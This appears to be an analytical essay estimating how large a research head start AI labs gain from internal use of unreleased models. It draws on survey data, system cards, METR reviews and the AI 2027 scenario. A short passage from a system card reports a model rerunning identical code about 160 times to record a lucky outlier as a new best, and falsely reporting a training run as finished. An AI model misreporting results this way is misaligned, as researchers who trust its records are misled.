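OpenAI attributes the pattern to researchers using the chips for other models when they could no longer use them for Astra. Its staff also described finding other uses for the chips. This explanation is plausible because chips are expensive and most teams have experiments waiting. If it is right, a rule that restricts one model may redirect a company's computing power without reducing it.

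But the comparison has no control group, and the starting point was unusual. If some of the training that OpenAI had paused for two weeks resumed in early August, part of the 17.2 per cent increase may have been ordinary work resuming. Some of the safety and security tests that had taken up most of Astra's computing power may also have finished.

Even if all of the increase was substitution, research output may still have changed, because the same chip can contribute more to one experiment than to another. Researchers had chosen to use a quarter of these chips on Astra-class models when they were free to use other models, which suggests that they expected to learn more from that work. Results from experiments on an older model also may not carry over to the new one.

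The loss of research value depends on how much more an hour of computing was worth on Astra than on other models. If it was worth the same on any model, the value of the research in these workloads would have fallen by about 2 per cent, the same as the number of chips. If, hypothetically, an hour on Astra was worth twice as much, the value would have fallen by about 14 per cent. OpenAI's figures are compatible with either result, but the first is hard to believe because OpenAI separately admitted that the August measures caused great cost and delays to frontier research.

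The effect may also have grown over time. In the first week, teams could turn to experiments they had already planned for other models. After a month, they might have run out of good ones, while experiments that depended on Astra were still on hold.

The episode is less useful for estimating a head start, because it mostly measured research *on* Astra. Early access also lets a company's staff do research *with* a model, by having it write code or run experiments on other models. The figures cover chips for reinforcement learning, so they can't show how much slower an engineer became after losing Astra as an assistant.

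### Research quality and the missing comparison

OpenAI measured how much its staff used the agents and also asked them about the quality of the agents' work. Staff interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". When OpenAI looked at a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people, but they said Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their advantage in ideas.

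This is still a set of opinions from people who work for the company, but it is better evidence about quality than any count of tokens or hours. A good idea about pretraining might use a few dollars of tokens and save months of work, while an agent could spend thousands of dollars on experiments from which nobody learns anything. The usage figures would make the second look more impressive.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. In a hypothetical trade, the median respondent would give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. Such a large share suggests that losing agents altogether would hurt their work. But the question was about frontier agents in general, and customers can buy very good ones. We can't infer from the answers how many colleagues a researcher would give up to have Astra in August instead of GPT-5.6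 Sol, which was already on sale.

A head start depends on that second comparison. Usage figures record what staff did with the models they had, so they can't show how many hours Astra saved that Sol would not have.

OpenAI could get closer to an answer by giving its next model to a random half of its research teams for a month, while the other half used the best publicly available model. Reviewers who didn't know which teams had the new model could then judge the results. But the company would have to keep its best tool from half its teams while its rivals were using theirs.

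## How much faster does research go with an unreleased model?

The size of a head start depends on how much faster research goes with a company's best internal model than with the best released one. If the internal model makes research 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the released model makes it 1.4 times as fast, the company works about 14 per cent faster than an otherwise identical company that has only the released model.

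No published study directly measures how much an unreleased model speeds up research. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic, which asked its researchers in March 2026 how much Claude Mythos Preview, then still internal, helped them.

### The fourfold estimate

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on how it uses AI to develop AI, reports a poll of 130 employees from across the company's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Most respondents had presumably used the model for five weeks at most.

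Counting only projects they would have done anyway keeps the figure from becoming absurdly large. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that nearly eliminated one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to spend four years on it, so the work was worth much less to the company than that much labour.

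Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question's wording or their own biases, and earlier research has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. The company still finds the claim plausible. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a geometric mean of about four, apparently from the same survey, and notes that the answers varied widely.

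That variation matters when one person's work depends on another's. Suppose half of a project's work goes eight times faster and the other half goes twice as fast. The geometric mean of the two speedups is four, but if the second half can start only when the first is finished, the whole project goes 3.2 times faster.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic means by the 4x figure and how far the company endorses it. Taken literally, the figure would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off without AI if each employee could do four hours of work in one hour without tiring. If that were true, the author would expect powerful AI much sooner.

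People may be working much faster on tasks that matter less. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, and METR suspects they had its earlier findings about overestimation in mind.

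### How far self-estimates can be wrong

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to do real tasks on their own projects, and decided at random for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24 per cent. Afterwards they believed it had reduced their time by 20 per cent, but the tasks had taken 19 per cent longer with AI.

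They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual, but their actual speed was about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they had overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's researchers made the same error, their true gain would be about 2.7 times instead of four.

This is only a rough correction. The developers used tools from early 2025, which were far weaker than Mythos Preview, and worked on code they already knew very well. The trial is better evidence that people misjudge AI's effect on their work than of how large that effect is now. Anthropic did not report a similar trial for Mythos Preview.

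Overestimation is less of a problem when comparing two models. If researchers exaggerate the help they get from both by the same factor, the error cancels out when one estimate is divided by the other. But they may be more enthusiastic about a model that has just arrived and exaggerate its help more.

### Mythos Preview and the model on sale

Anthropic had also asked 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6, the best Claude model on sale in March. They estimated productivity gains of 30 to 700 per cent, with a mean of 152 per cent and a median of 100 per cent, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy of Redwood's post. Their estimated output was therefore about 2.5 times what it would be without AI by the mean, or twice by the median.

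Compared with the fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview, this suggests that researchers produced 1.6 to 2 times as much with the internal model as with the released one. But the samples differ greatly in size, and the two surveys may not have asked the same question. Staff could also have become better at using agents between the surveys, in which case some of the difference is due to their own learning.

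A twin company without Mythos Preview could also have used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which was available in March. If GPT-5.4 was better than Opus 4.6 for some research, Mythos Preview's advantage over the models on sale was smaller there than a comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests.

An outside partner tested the two Claude models on an unpublished machine learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. An early version of Mythos Preview found four of them and Opus 4.6 found two. The partner estimated that an experienced research engineer would take between several days and a week to think of, implement and test Mythos Preview's four insights.

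The test may understate what Mythos Preview could do, because the model had little time to run experiments. But the problem was unusually suitable for AI, with a clear goal, quick feedback and no dependence on a large existing codebase. The testers also found that Mythos Preview judged its own ideas poorly and drew overconfident conclusions.

Anthropic's own tests are even more tightly defined. In one, a model is given code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster on average, compared with 34 times for Opus 4.6. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic warns that these results don't show how much the models would speed up real training, since they depend on how inefficient the original code was.

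### From faster work to faster research

By Amdahl's law, a fourfold speedup on some tasks can leave research as a whole less than twice as fast. If half the work goes four times as fast and the other half doesn't change, the total time falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so research goes 1.6 times as fast. Doubling the overall speed would take a fourfold speedup on two-thirds of the work.

The next table applies the same formula to both models, using the mean estimate of 2.5 for Opus 4.6 and the estimate of 4 for Mythos Preview. Each row assumes a different hypothetical share of research work that speeds up.

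| Share of work that speeds up | Overall speed with Opus 4.6 | Overall speed with Mythos Preview | Advantage of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.18 times | 1.23 times | 5% |
| 50% | 1.43 times | 1.60 times | 12% |
| 75% | 1.82 times | 2.29 times | 26% |
| 100% | 2.50 times | 4.00 times | 60% |

Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by another method. It estimated how strongly AI progress responds to researchers' output, and calculated that Mythos Preview had less than doubled the overall pace of progress. The main limit was computing power, which researchers still need to test promising ideas at large scale. Anthropic estimated that productivity would have to rise roughly fortyfold, about ten times the increase so far, for the pace of progress to double.

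Anthropic doesn't give its exact estimate of the overall speed-up, but the fortyfold figure allows a guess. Under Amdahl's law, a fortyfold gain doubles the overall speed if it applies to about 51 per cent of the work. A fourfold gain on the same share would make research about 1.6 times as fast. Alternatively, each doubling of output might raise the speed of research by the same percentage. If a fortyfold gain, which is about 5.3 doublings, again doubles the overall speed, each doubling adds about 14 per cent, and a fourfold gain would make research about 1.3 times as fast.

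Either way, Mythos Preview's estimated advantage over Opus 4.6 is small. If researchers produced 1.6 to 2 times as much with the newer model, research as a whole went about 9 to 14 per cent faster on the second assumption, or 12 to 20 per cent faster if AI speeds up half the work. These figures have all the weaknesses of the surveys, so they are only a rough guide, but they are probably closer to the truth than the impression given by "four times as much output".

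As Anthropic's staff produced more code, human review became a new bottleneck, and working with capable models generated far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. These bottlenecks are also why the share of code written by AI, more than 80 per cent by May, is a poor measure of the speed of research.

### Where the model fell short

The system card gives examples of work that Mythos Preview did badly, which help explain why people remained a bottleneck. In one, a user asked for a tutorial on adapting chip optimisations to a different kind of chip. The user found four factual errors and asked for a "triple-check", which turned up four more, including a function that the model had invented. The model also reported that a training run had finished, because it mistook the target for the progress so far.

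In another case, a user asked whether Anthropic's API accepts two user messages in a row. The model first said yes and then said no, each time with a confident explanation. It tested the question only when the user asked it to, and a single call showed that the first answer was right.

The third example is more worrying for research. After optimising a piece of code, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement. Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. A researcher who trusted the record would have believed in an improvement that did not exist.

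Anthropic chose these examples to illustrate the model's limits, so they can't show how often such failures happened. But Anthropic says they reflect recurring problems, which several full-time employees had been trying to fix for months. Someone has to check for mistakes like these, which reduces the time the model saves.

A survey of 18 employees gave similar results. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50 per cent chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding tools. The reported weaknesses included research taste, checking results and managing vague, week-long tasks.

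The models' judgement seems to have been improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and had various models suggest a next step. A separate Claude model, which was given the outcome of the session, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, was 51 per cent.

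In these cases, the researcher was already known to have chosen poorly. In 127 other cases where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. A model like this could give a useful second opinion, but a team that always followed its advice would probably do worse.

### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses it if it can either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress, roughly by compressing two years of progress into one. The speedup has to come from AI rather than from hiring more people or buying more chips.

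The company regards a doubling as an early warning. Its most serious concern, according to the August 2026 *Risk Report* as quoted by Mowshowitz, is that AI could improve AI in a compounding process and, within a year, have the same effect as scaling up by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion.

Anthropic looks for acceleration using its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, and estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Anthropic plots the scores of its successive best models over time, chooses a breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to those after. If the second line is twice as steep as the first, scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

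With Mythos Preview included, growth was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast after the breakpoint as before it, depending on where the breakpoint was placed. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, an online analysis of the results, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

The higher ratio is weak evidence of a lasting change because the steeper line depends on a single jump, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The size of that jump is also uncertain, since few benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Still, even the lowest ratio was close to the doubling Anthropic was watching for, so the company had to explain what caused it.

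Anthropic concluded that the cause was human research. It interviewed the people responsible for the advances it could identify, and they confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. This is the company's most direct evidence, but outsiders can't check it because the advances are secret, though Anthropic gave external reviewers some additional detail. The interviews would also be better at ruling out a major contribution from AI than at detecting many small ones, such as faster debugging on every project.

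Anthropic also argues that Mythos Preview's score on the index reflects the research that went into building it, which staff did with older models. The score therefore can't show how much Mythos Preview sped up work on its successors. That speedup matters more for a head start, and in April Anthropic could not yet determine it from the trend.

In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller or different than first thought. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it mainly investigated positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

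The company decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. It relied mostly on a qualitative judgement from daily use that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones.

### METR's outside review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines an earlier version of this argument. It covers the February report, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. The review applies to Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not to Mythos Preview.

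Anthropic gave METR a non-public document with some results of its monitoring for acceleration, an internal review of the report, and the questions from its staff survey. METR also used material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", which covers everything from impossible to almost even odds. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged employees to play down the model's abilities.

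Five of the 16 respondents at first gave a more optimistic answer about the model. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The criticism that matters most for estimating research speed is that Anthropic had focused on full automation. Even without full automation, research could accelerate enormously if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction. Anthropic's April analysis of Mythos Preview considered this possibility but judged it unlikely by default.

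METR suggested finer answer options, larger samples and more neutral questions. It also wanted Anthropic to track other signs of progress, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power.

METR agreed with the conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had been on sale for months without credible reports that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Outsiders will never have this kind of evidence from public use for a model that stays internal.

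### The judgement since April

In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was still well below the level of the company's human engineers and that its capabilities were on the expected trend line. METR's tests were consistent with this. Later that summer, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research and did not cross the threshold either.

Anthropic went further in its August *Risk Report*, acknowledging that AI was making its internal research significantly faster. But it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which covered both statements. Axios reported that the company was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to automate research.

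Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile the index with the AI progress he saw. On Anthropic's chart, the Opus models were still on the old trend line and the Mythos models were only several months ahead of it, which would suggest that AI had made little difference. He considered whether progress might be getting harder at the same time, but doubted that this fully explained the mismatch.

If he is right even in part, the trend test can miss a real speedup from AI. Suppose that without AI, progress would have slowed to two-thirds of its old pace because the easy improvements were gone, and that AI made research 1.5 times as fast. The two effects would cancel out and the line would stay straight. A straight line could therefore mean that AI is keeping progress from slowing, though Anthropic treats it as good evidence that AI is not accelerating progress.

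Anthropic reported that the later Claude Fable 5.1's ability to accelerate internal research was in line with current trends. It gave no speed-up figure for that model or for Model 2, which had a clear lead on Anthropic's test of diagnosing research problems.

The August judgement puts an upper limit on the advantage of internal access. If research with Anthropic's best internal models went less than twice as fast as with no AI, it also went less than twice as fast as with the models on sale, provided those helped at all. The advantage was probably much smaller than that, because customers could already buy Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and Anthropic considered Model 2 only slightly more capable overall.

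## How large a head start does early access add up to?

With plausible numbers for 2026, early access to one model gives a company a head start of about half a month of research progress. The head start could become much larger if internal models did most of the research.

### A simple formula

Compared with its imaginary twin, which has to use the best model on sale until each new one is released, a company's head start is

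head start = *L* × (*s*<sub>internal</sub> − *s*<sub>public</sub>),

where *L* is the calendar gap in months, *s*<sub>internal</sub> is the research speed-up from the company's best internal model, and *s*<sub>public</sub> is the speed-up from the best model on sale. A speed-up of 1 is the pace without AI, so the result is in months of progress at that pace.

Suppose the calendar gap is 3.5 months, about as long as Anthropic took to release Fable 5 after deploying Mythos Preview internally. Suppose also that half of all research work goes 4 times as fast with the internal model and 2.5 times as fast with the public one. These inputs are illustrative, though they loosely follow estimates by Anthropic's staff. By Amdahl's law, research as a whole goes 1.6 times as fast with the internal model and 1.43 times as fast with the public one. In 3.5 months the company makes 5.6 months of progress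 and the twin makes 5, so the head start is about 0.6 months.

Once the model is on sale, the twin also works 1.6 times as fast, so the company's lead stops growing. The twin takes about 11 days to reach the point the company had reached on release day, and it stays 11 days behind after that.

The next table varies the inputs, all of which are illustrative. The last column gives the twin's delay in calendar time.

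| Hypothetical case | Calendar gap | Internal speed-up | Public speed-up | Head start | Twin's delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 3.5 months | 1.60 | 1.43 | 0.6 months | 11 days |
| Shorter gap | 1.5 months | 1.60 | 1.43 | 0.3 months | 5 days |
| Internal model only slightly better (3 times as fast on half the work) | 3.5 months | 1.50 | 1.43 | 0.3 months | 5 days |
| Both models help with three-quarters of the work | 3.5 months | 2.29 | 1.82 | 1.6 months | 22 days |
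| Internal model automates most research (20 times as fast on 90% of the work, against 4 times on 75%) | 3.5 months | 6.90 | 2.29 | 16 months | 71 days |

In the last case, the company gains 16 months of progress in 3.5 months. But the twin is only 71 days behind, because it can work almost seven times as fast once it gets the same model. In this simple version, the twin's delay is always shorter than the calendar gap. The months of progress better measure how much more advanced the company's technology is, while the days of delay better measure how long outsiders would need to reach the point the company was at when they got the model.

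### Repeated gaps and compounding

Companies release several models a year, so these gaps add up. Three gaps of 3.5 months, each with the same speed difference as in the first example, would give a head start of 1.8 months over a year. The twin would make about 17 months of progress in that year, so the company would get about a tenth further than the twin.

If the speeds change over time, the head start is the area between the two curves,

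∫ (*s*<sub>internal</sub>(*t*) − *s*<sub>public</sub>(*t*)) d*t*.

Periods when a company has two unreleased models therefore count only once. In the first example, even a company that always had a better internal model would gain only about 2.1 months a year.

The head start can also compound, because a company that is ahead gets its next model sooner. Suppose the next model would take eight months to build at the normal pace. The company works at 1.6 times that pace and finishes in five months. The twin works more slowly for the first 3.5 months and finishes 11 days later.

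If the next model raises research speed from 1.6 to 2, the company gains another 1.4 months of progress during the second 3.5-month gap, and starting 11 days earlier adds 0.15 months. After two models it is 2.15 months of progress ahead, of which only 0.15 comes from compounding. Compounding would matter more only if each model raised research speed by a lot and the next followed quickly.

### A constant delay can hide a growing gap

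The head start can grow even if the calendar gap stays the same. Suppose research speed-ups double every six months, and the public model is always three months behind the internal one. When the internal model gives a speed-up of 2, the public one gives 1.4, so the company gains 0.6 months of progress each month on a twin that has only the public model. When the speed-ups reach 8 and 5.7, it gains 2.3 months each month. The twin's delay stays at a little under a month because the ratio of the two speeds doesn't change.

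If progress is faster than exponential, the ratio grows too. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 online post about access for outside safety researchers, illustrates this with numbers from a forecasting model by the AI Futures Project. In the forecast for June 2028, the best internal model speeds up software research by a factor of 2.8, and a model three months older by a factor of about 2. By February 2029, the factors are 84 and 9. With the same three-month delay, the company's monthly gain on the twin therefore rises from 0.8 months of progress to 75 months.

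These are projections, and the author adds question marks to some of the early figures. But the author thinks delays before Mythos Preview made little difference because successive models were so similar, which fits the small head start in the first example.

A commenter on *Speculating on secret intelligence explosions* points out that if progress speeds up but companies release models as often as before, each public release has to be a bigger step. Similarly, Buck and Anders estimate that insiders know what outsiders will learn 2.5 months later, and note that the same lead would amount to far more information during very rapid progress.

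### How *AI 2027* uses the gap

The best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose American competitors are three to nine months behind. The scenario's "progress multiplier" is almost the same as a research speed-up. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier applies only to progress from better algorithms, which is about half of AI progress in the scenario, and the rest comes from more computing power.

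OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 1.5 in early 2026 with its model Agent-1, which it then releases because competitors are catching up. By January 2027 the latest Agent-1 gives a multiplier of 2, and its unreleased successor, Agent-2, gives 3. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because it is dangerous, but also to focus on its own research. Agent-3 raises the multiplier to 4 in March and 10 in June. The public gets nothing comparable until July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version.

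If the best public model gives a multiplier of 2 throughout those six months, and each internal multiplier holds until the next one, OpenBrain's head start comes to about 16 months of algorithmic progress, half of it gained in June.

The scenario's Chinese company, DeepCent, is an even clearer example of how the length of a delay can be misleading. In mid-2026, it is about six months behind OpenBrain, whose multiplier is only about 1.5. By August 2027, after China has stolen Agent-2, DeepCent is only two months behind. But its multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, so OpenBrain pulls ahead by another 15 months of progress every month.

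Such large numbers can't last, because research eventually runs into diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give the example of a field whose limits human researchers would reach in five to ten years. With a multiplier of 100, AI would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A head start of several years is therefore possible only if several years of progress remain.

The early part of the scenario roughly matches Anthropic's judgement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of research. The later part is much more speculative. By the scenario's own estimate, events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower than it describes, and a July 2025 update pushed its median date for a superhuman coder a year and a half later.

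### What could shrink the head start?

One objection is that AI companies don't have enough chips to test all the ideas that a better model could produce. Economists treat this as a question of whether research labour can replace computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assume that the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

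θ*A*<sup>φ</sup> *F*(*C*, *R*)<sup>λ</sup>.

Here *C* is computing power for research, *R* is the labour of people and AI models, and *F* combines the two. The constant θ sets the overall pace, φ reflects whether new ideas get easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for some wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips, for example through better-designed experiments, and progress can keep accelerating if φ + λ is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, the supply of chips limits research however much labour there is, and progress could accelerate without limit only if φ alone were above 1. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused the same acceleration without AI.

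They estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic version gives 2.58, meaning labour can easily replace chips. A second version, based on how many experiments a company can afford at close to the size of its largest models, gives roughly zero. The results differ because computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but experiments of that size became more expensive as models grew.

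The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That implies the number of large experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong. Newer theory hasn't settled the question either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only how AI labour can replace human labour and leaves out the bottleneck of computing power for experiments.

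Limited computing power is a good reason to expect a small head start, but the estimate of 0.6 months already accounts for it by assuming that AI can't speed up half of the work. Even if the internal model did the other half instantly, the head start would be only two months. *AI 2027* also allows for this bottleneck. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders in March 2027, each working at 30 times human speed, but its algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

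Another objection is that unfinished models are not much use. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* recalls that OpenAI gave outsiders access to the GPT-4 base model quite freely, but most of them didn't care because the finished model was so much more useful. If an internal model starts out no better than the public one and improves steadily until its release, its average advantage is half its advantage at release, and the head start in the first example falls to 0.3 months.

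The calendar gap starts when staff begin to use the model for real work, not when pretraining ends. Anthropic's researchers gave their fourfold estimate for Mythos Preview within about five weeks of getting an early version, and they presumably found it useful well before it was ready for customers. If a model is good at coding, staff may also put up with faults that customers would not.

Large models also need many chips to run. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an estimate that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply it grows only three- to fourfold. Every chip that runs an assistant for staff is unavailable for experiments or paying customers. If the internal model took enough chips from experiments to slow research by 5 per cent, its speed-up in the first example would fall from 1.6 to 1.52, and the head start would fall by almost half.

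But staff can save the most expensive model for the hardest problems and use a cheaper one for the rest. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses only 6 per cent of its computing power to run 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and 25 per cent for experiments. These shares are fictional, but a company can reasonably devote a lot of computing power to running a model that makes its experiments more productive.

Security problems can interrupt internal use of an unreleased model, as they did at OpenAI in August 2026. If staff lost access for two weeks of a 3.5-month gap and used the public model instead, the head start would fall from 0.6 to 0.5 months. If a fifth of the company's research also stopped for those two weeks, the head start would fall to less than 0.4 months.

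The twin would lose some of this time too, because it trains the same model and has to fix the same weaknesses in its training systems. Only restrictions on using the model for other research reduce the head start directly. Customers also lose some time to security. When OpenAI announced Astra, it warned that safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, according to Mink in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*.

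If an early version improves steadily and also slows other research by 5 per cent, these deductions together would leave the company only about a day ahead. The company would probably notice that the model wasn't worth running and use it less. Even so, the head start from any one model in 2026 could be close to zero.

### Rivals

Rival developers have internal models too, so a company's lead over a rival depends on how much more its own internal model speeds up research. If one company's model gives a speed-up of 1.6 and the other's gives 1.5, the first company gains about 0.35 months of progress on the second over 3.5 months.

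Rivals may still want each other's tools. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API in August 2025 because OpenAI staff were using Claude Code ahead of the GPT-5 launch, according to *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay gives a hypothetical example in which Anthropic has the better coding model and Google DeepMind has the better science model. Anthropic can then use its coding model to build a better science model. If DeepMind can use the same coding model, Anthropic loses that advantage, and DeepMind may win because it has better scientific data.

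A company can therefore protect its lead by delaying a release. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 note from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges that releasing a model reduces the leader's advantage. The company with the speed-up of 1.6 would keep its 0.35-month gain over the rival by withholding its model.

A small lead matters more if it compounds. Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei's view that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help build better ones. In the two-model example, compounding added only 0.15 months. For a lead to last, AI would have to help much more than it seems to now, or the company would need another advantage, such as more chips. Even in *AI 2027*, DeepCent is slower mainly because it lacks computing power.

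### Outside researchers

Outside researchers have to wait for a model's release. They also tend to have less money and fewer chips than the imaginary twin, and the access gap continues after the release. Suppose staff work 1.6 times as fast with a released model, but an outside group works only 1.5 times as fast because of budgets and restrictions. Over a year, the group would fall behind by 1.2 months of progress, twice the head start from the 3.5-month wait. For these researchers, the terms of access may matter more than the release date.

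*Model access for third-parties* predicts that public models will stay three to six months behind internal ones, and suggests that the advantage of having the best model could grow from 2 to 60 times. The paper says this probably exaggerates the effect on safety researchers, since AI will help less with much of their work than with software.

Some models may never reach outsiders. In mid-2026 the author gave a perhaps 10 per cent chance that Mythos-class models would be the last generation on general sale. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so that hasn't happened yet. But the author thought companies would more likely than not keep superhuman AI researchers from the public until they had built something more powerful.

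### Open-weight models

Researchers who rely on open-weight models are further behind. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. In longer simulated attacks on a company network, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

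Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists similar gaps in more recent tests. The table compares these gaps with Epoch AI's estimates from a general index of ability.

| Published | What the test measures | Gap to released closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months | AISI |
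| July 2026 | Long simulated attacks | Almost 7 months | AISI |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

None of these tests measures AI research, and the true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can't prepare as easily for private tests, which may explain the difference. Buck and Anders add that open-weight developers have probably trained their models heavily on closed models' answers. If so, their own algorithms are further behind than their models' scores suggest.

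All these estimates compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can already use. The lag between open-weight models and internal models also includes the calendar gap. A gap of 3.5 months increases the lag from 4 to 10 months to about 7 to 14 months.

Much of that range is shorter than the lag in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a blog post by Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors. He puts the best open-source models a year or two behind the leading companies' models and expects the fastest progress to last only a year or two. On his timing, that crucial period could be over before open models catch up. With a seven-month lag, open models would arrive while the period was still under way, though they could be very far behind in ability by then.

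Open-weight models can be retrained, and they can also be very cheap to run. AISI estimates that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with a small budget could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, which helps if the model is good enough for the task.

### Does practice outlast the release?

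Mink argues that what staff learn by using a model early may remain an advantage after the model's public release. OpenAI's staff have also had time to build tools around the company's models, such as experimental features that let its coding agent keep notes during long tasks and search its earlier work.

Such tools can matter as much as a new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a basic setup with agents that use the best software built around those models, on a programming test. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the extra software raised the average success rate by almost 40 per cent. Historically, even the newest model in a basic setup did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. A customer who gets a new model on release day may therefore do worse with it at first than staff did with an older one.

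The difference had narrowed in the most recent results, though AISI could not tell whether the tools had become less important or the test had become too easy. Outsiders also built the tools in this comparison, so people outside a company can learn to use its models well.

In the simple formula, practice changes when the head start arrives but not how large it is. Suppose everyone needs two months to learn to use a new model well. The twin will be slow for two months after the release, but the company's staff were also slow for their first two months with the model. If both learn at the same rate, these delays cancel out and the head start is still 0.6 months.

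Practice adds to the head start only if staff learn something that outsiders can't, or if what they learn helps them with the next model. Practice could also reduce the head start if the company sells the model with tools its staff developed, because customers can then skip some of the learning that staff had to do.

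## Should the gap be shortened, or only disclosed?

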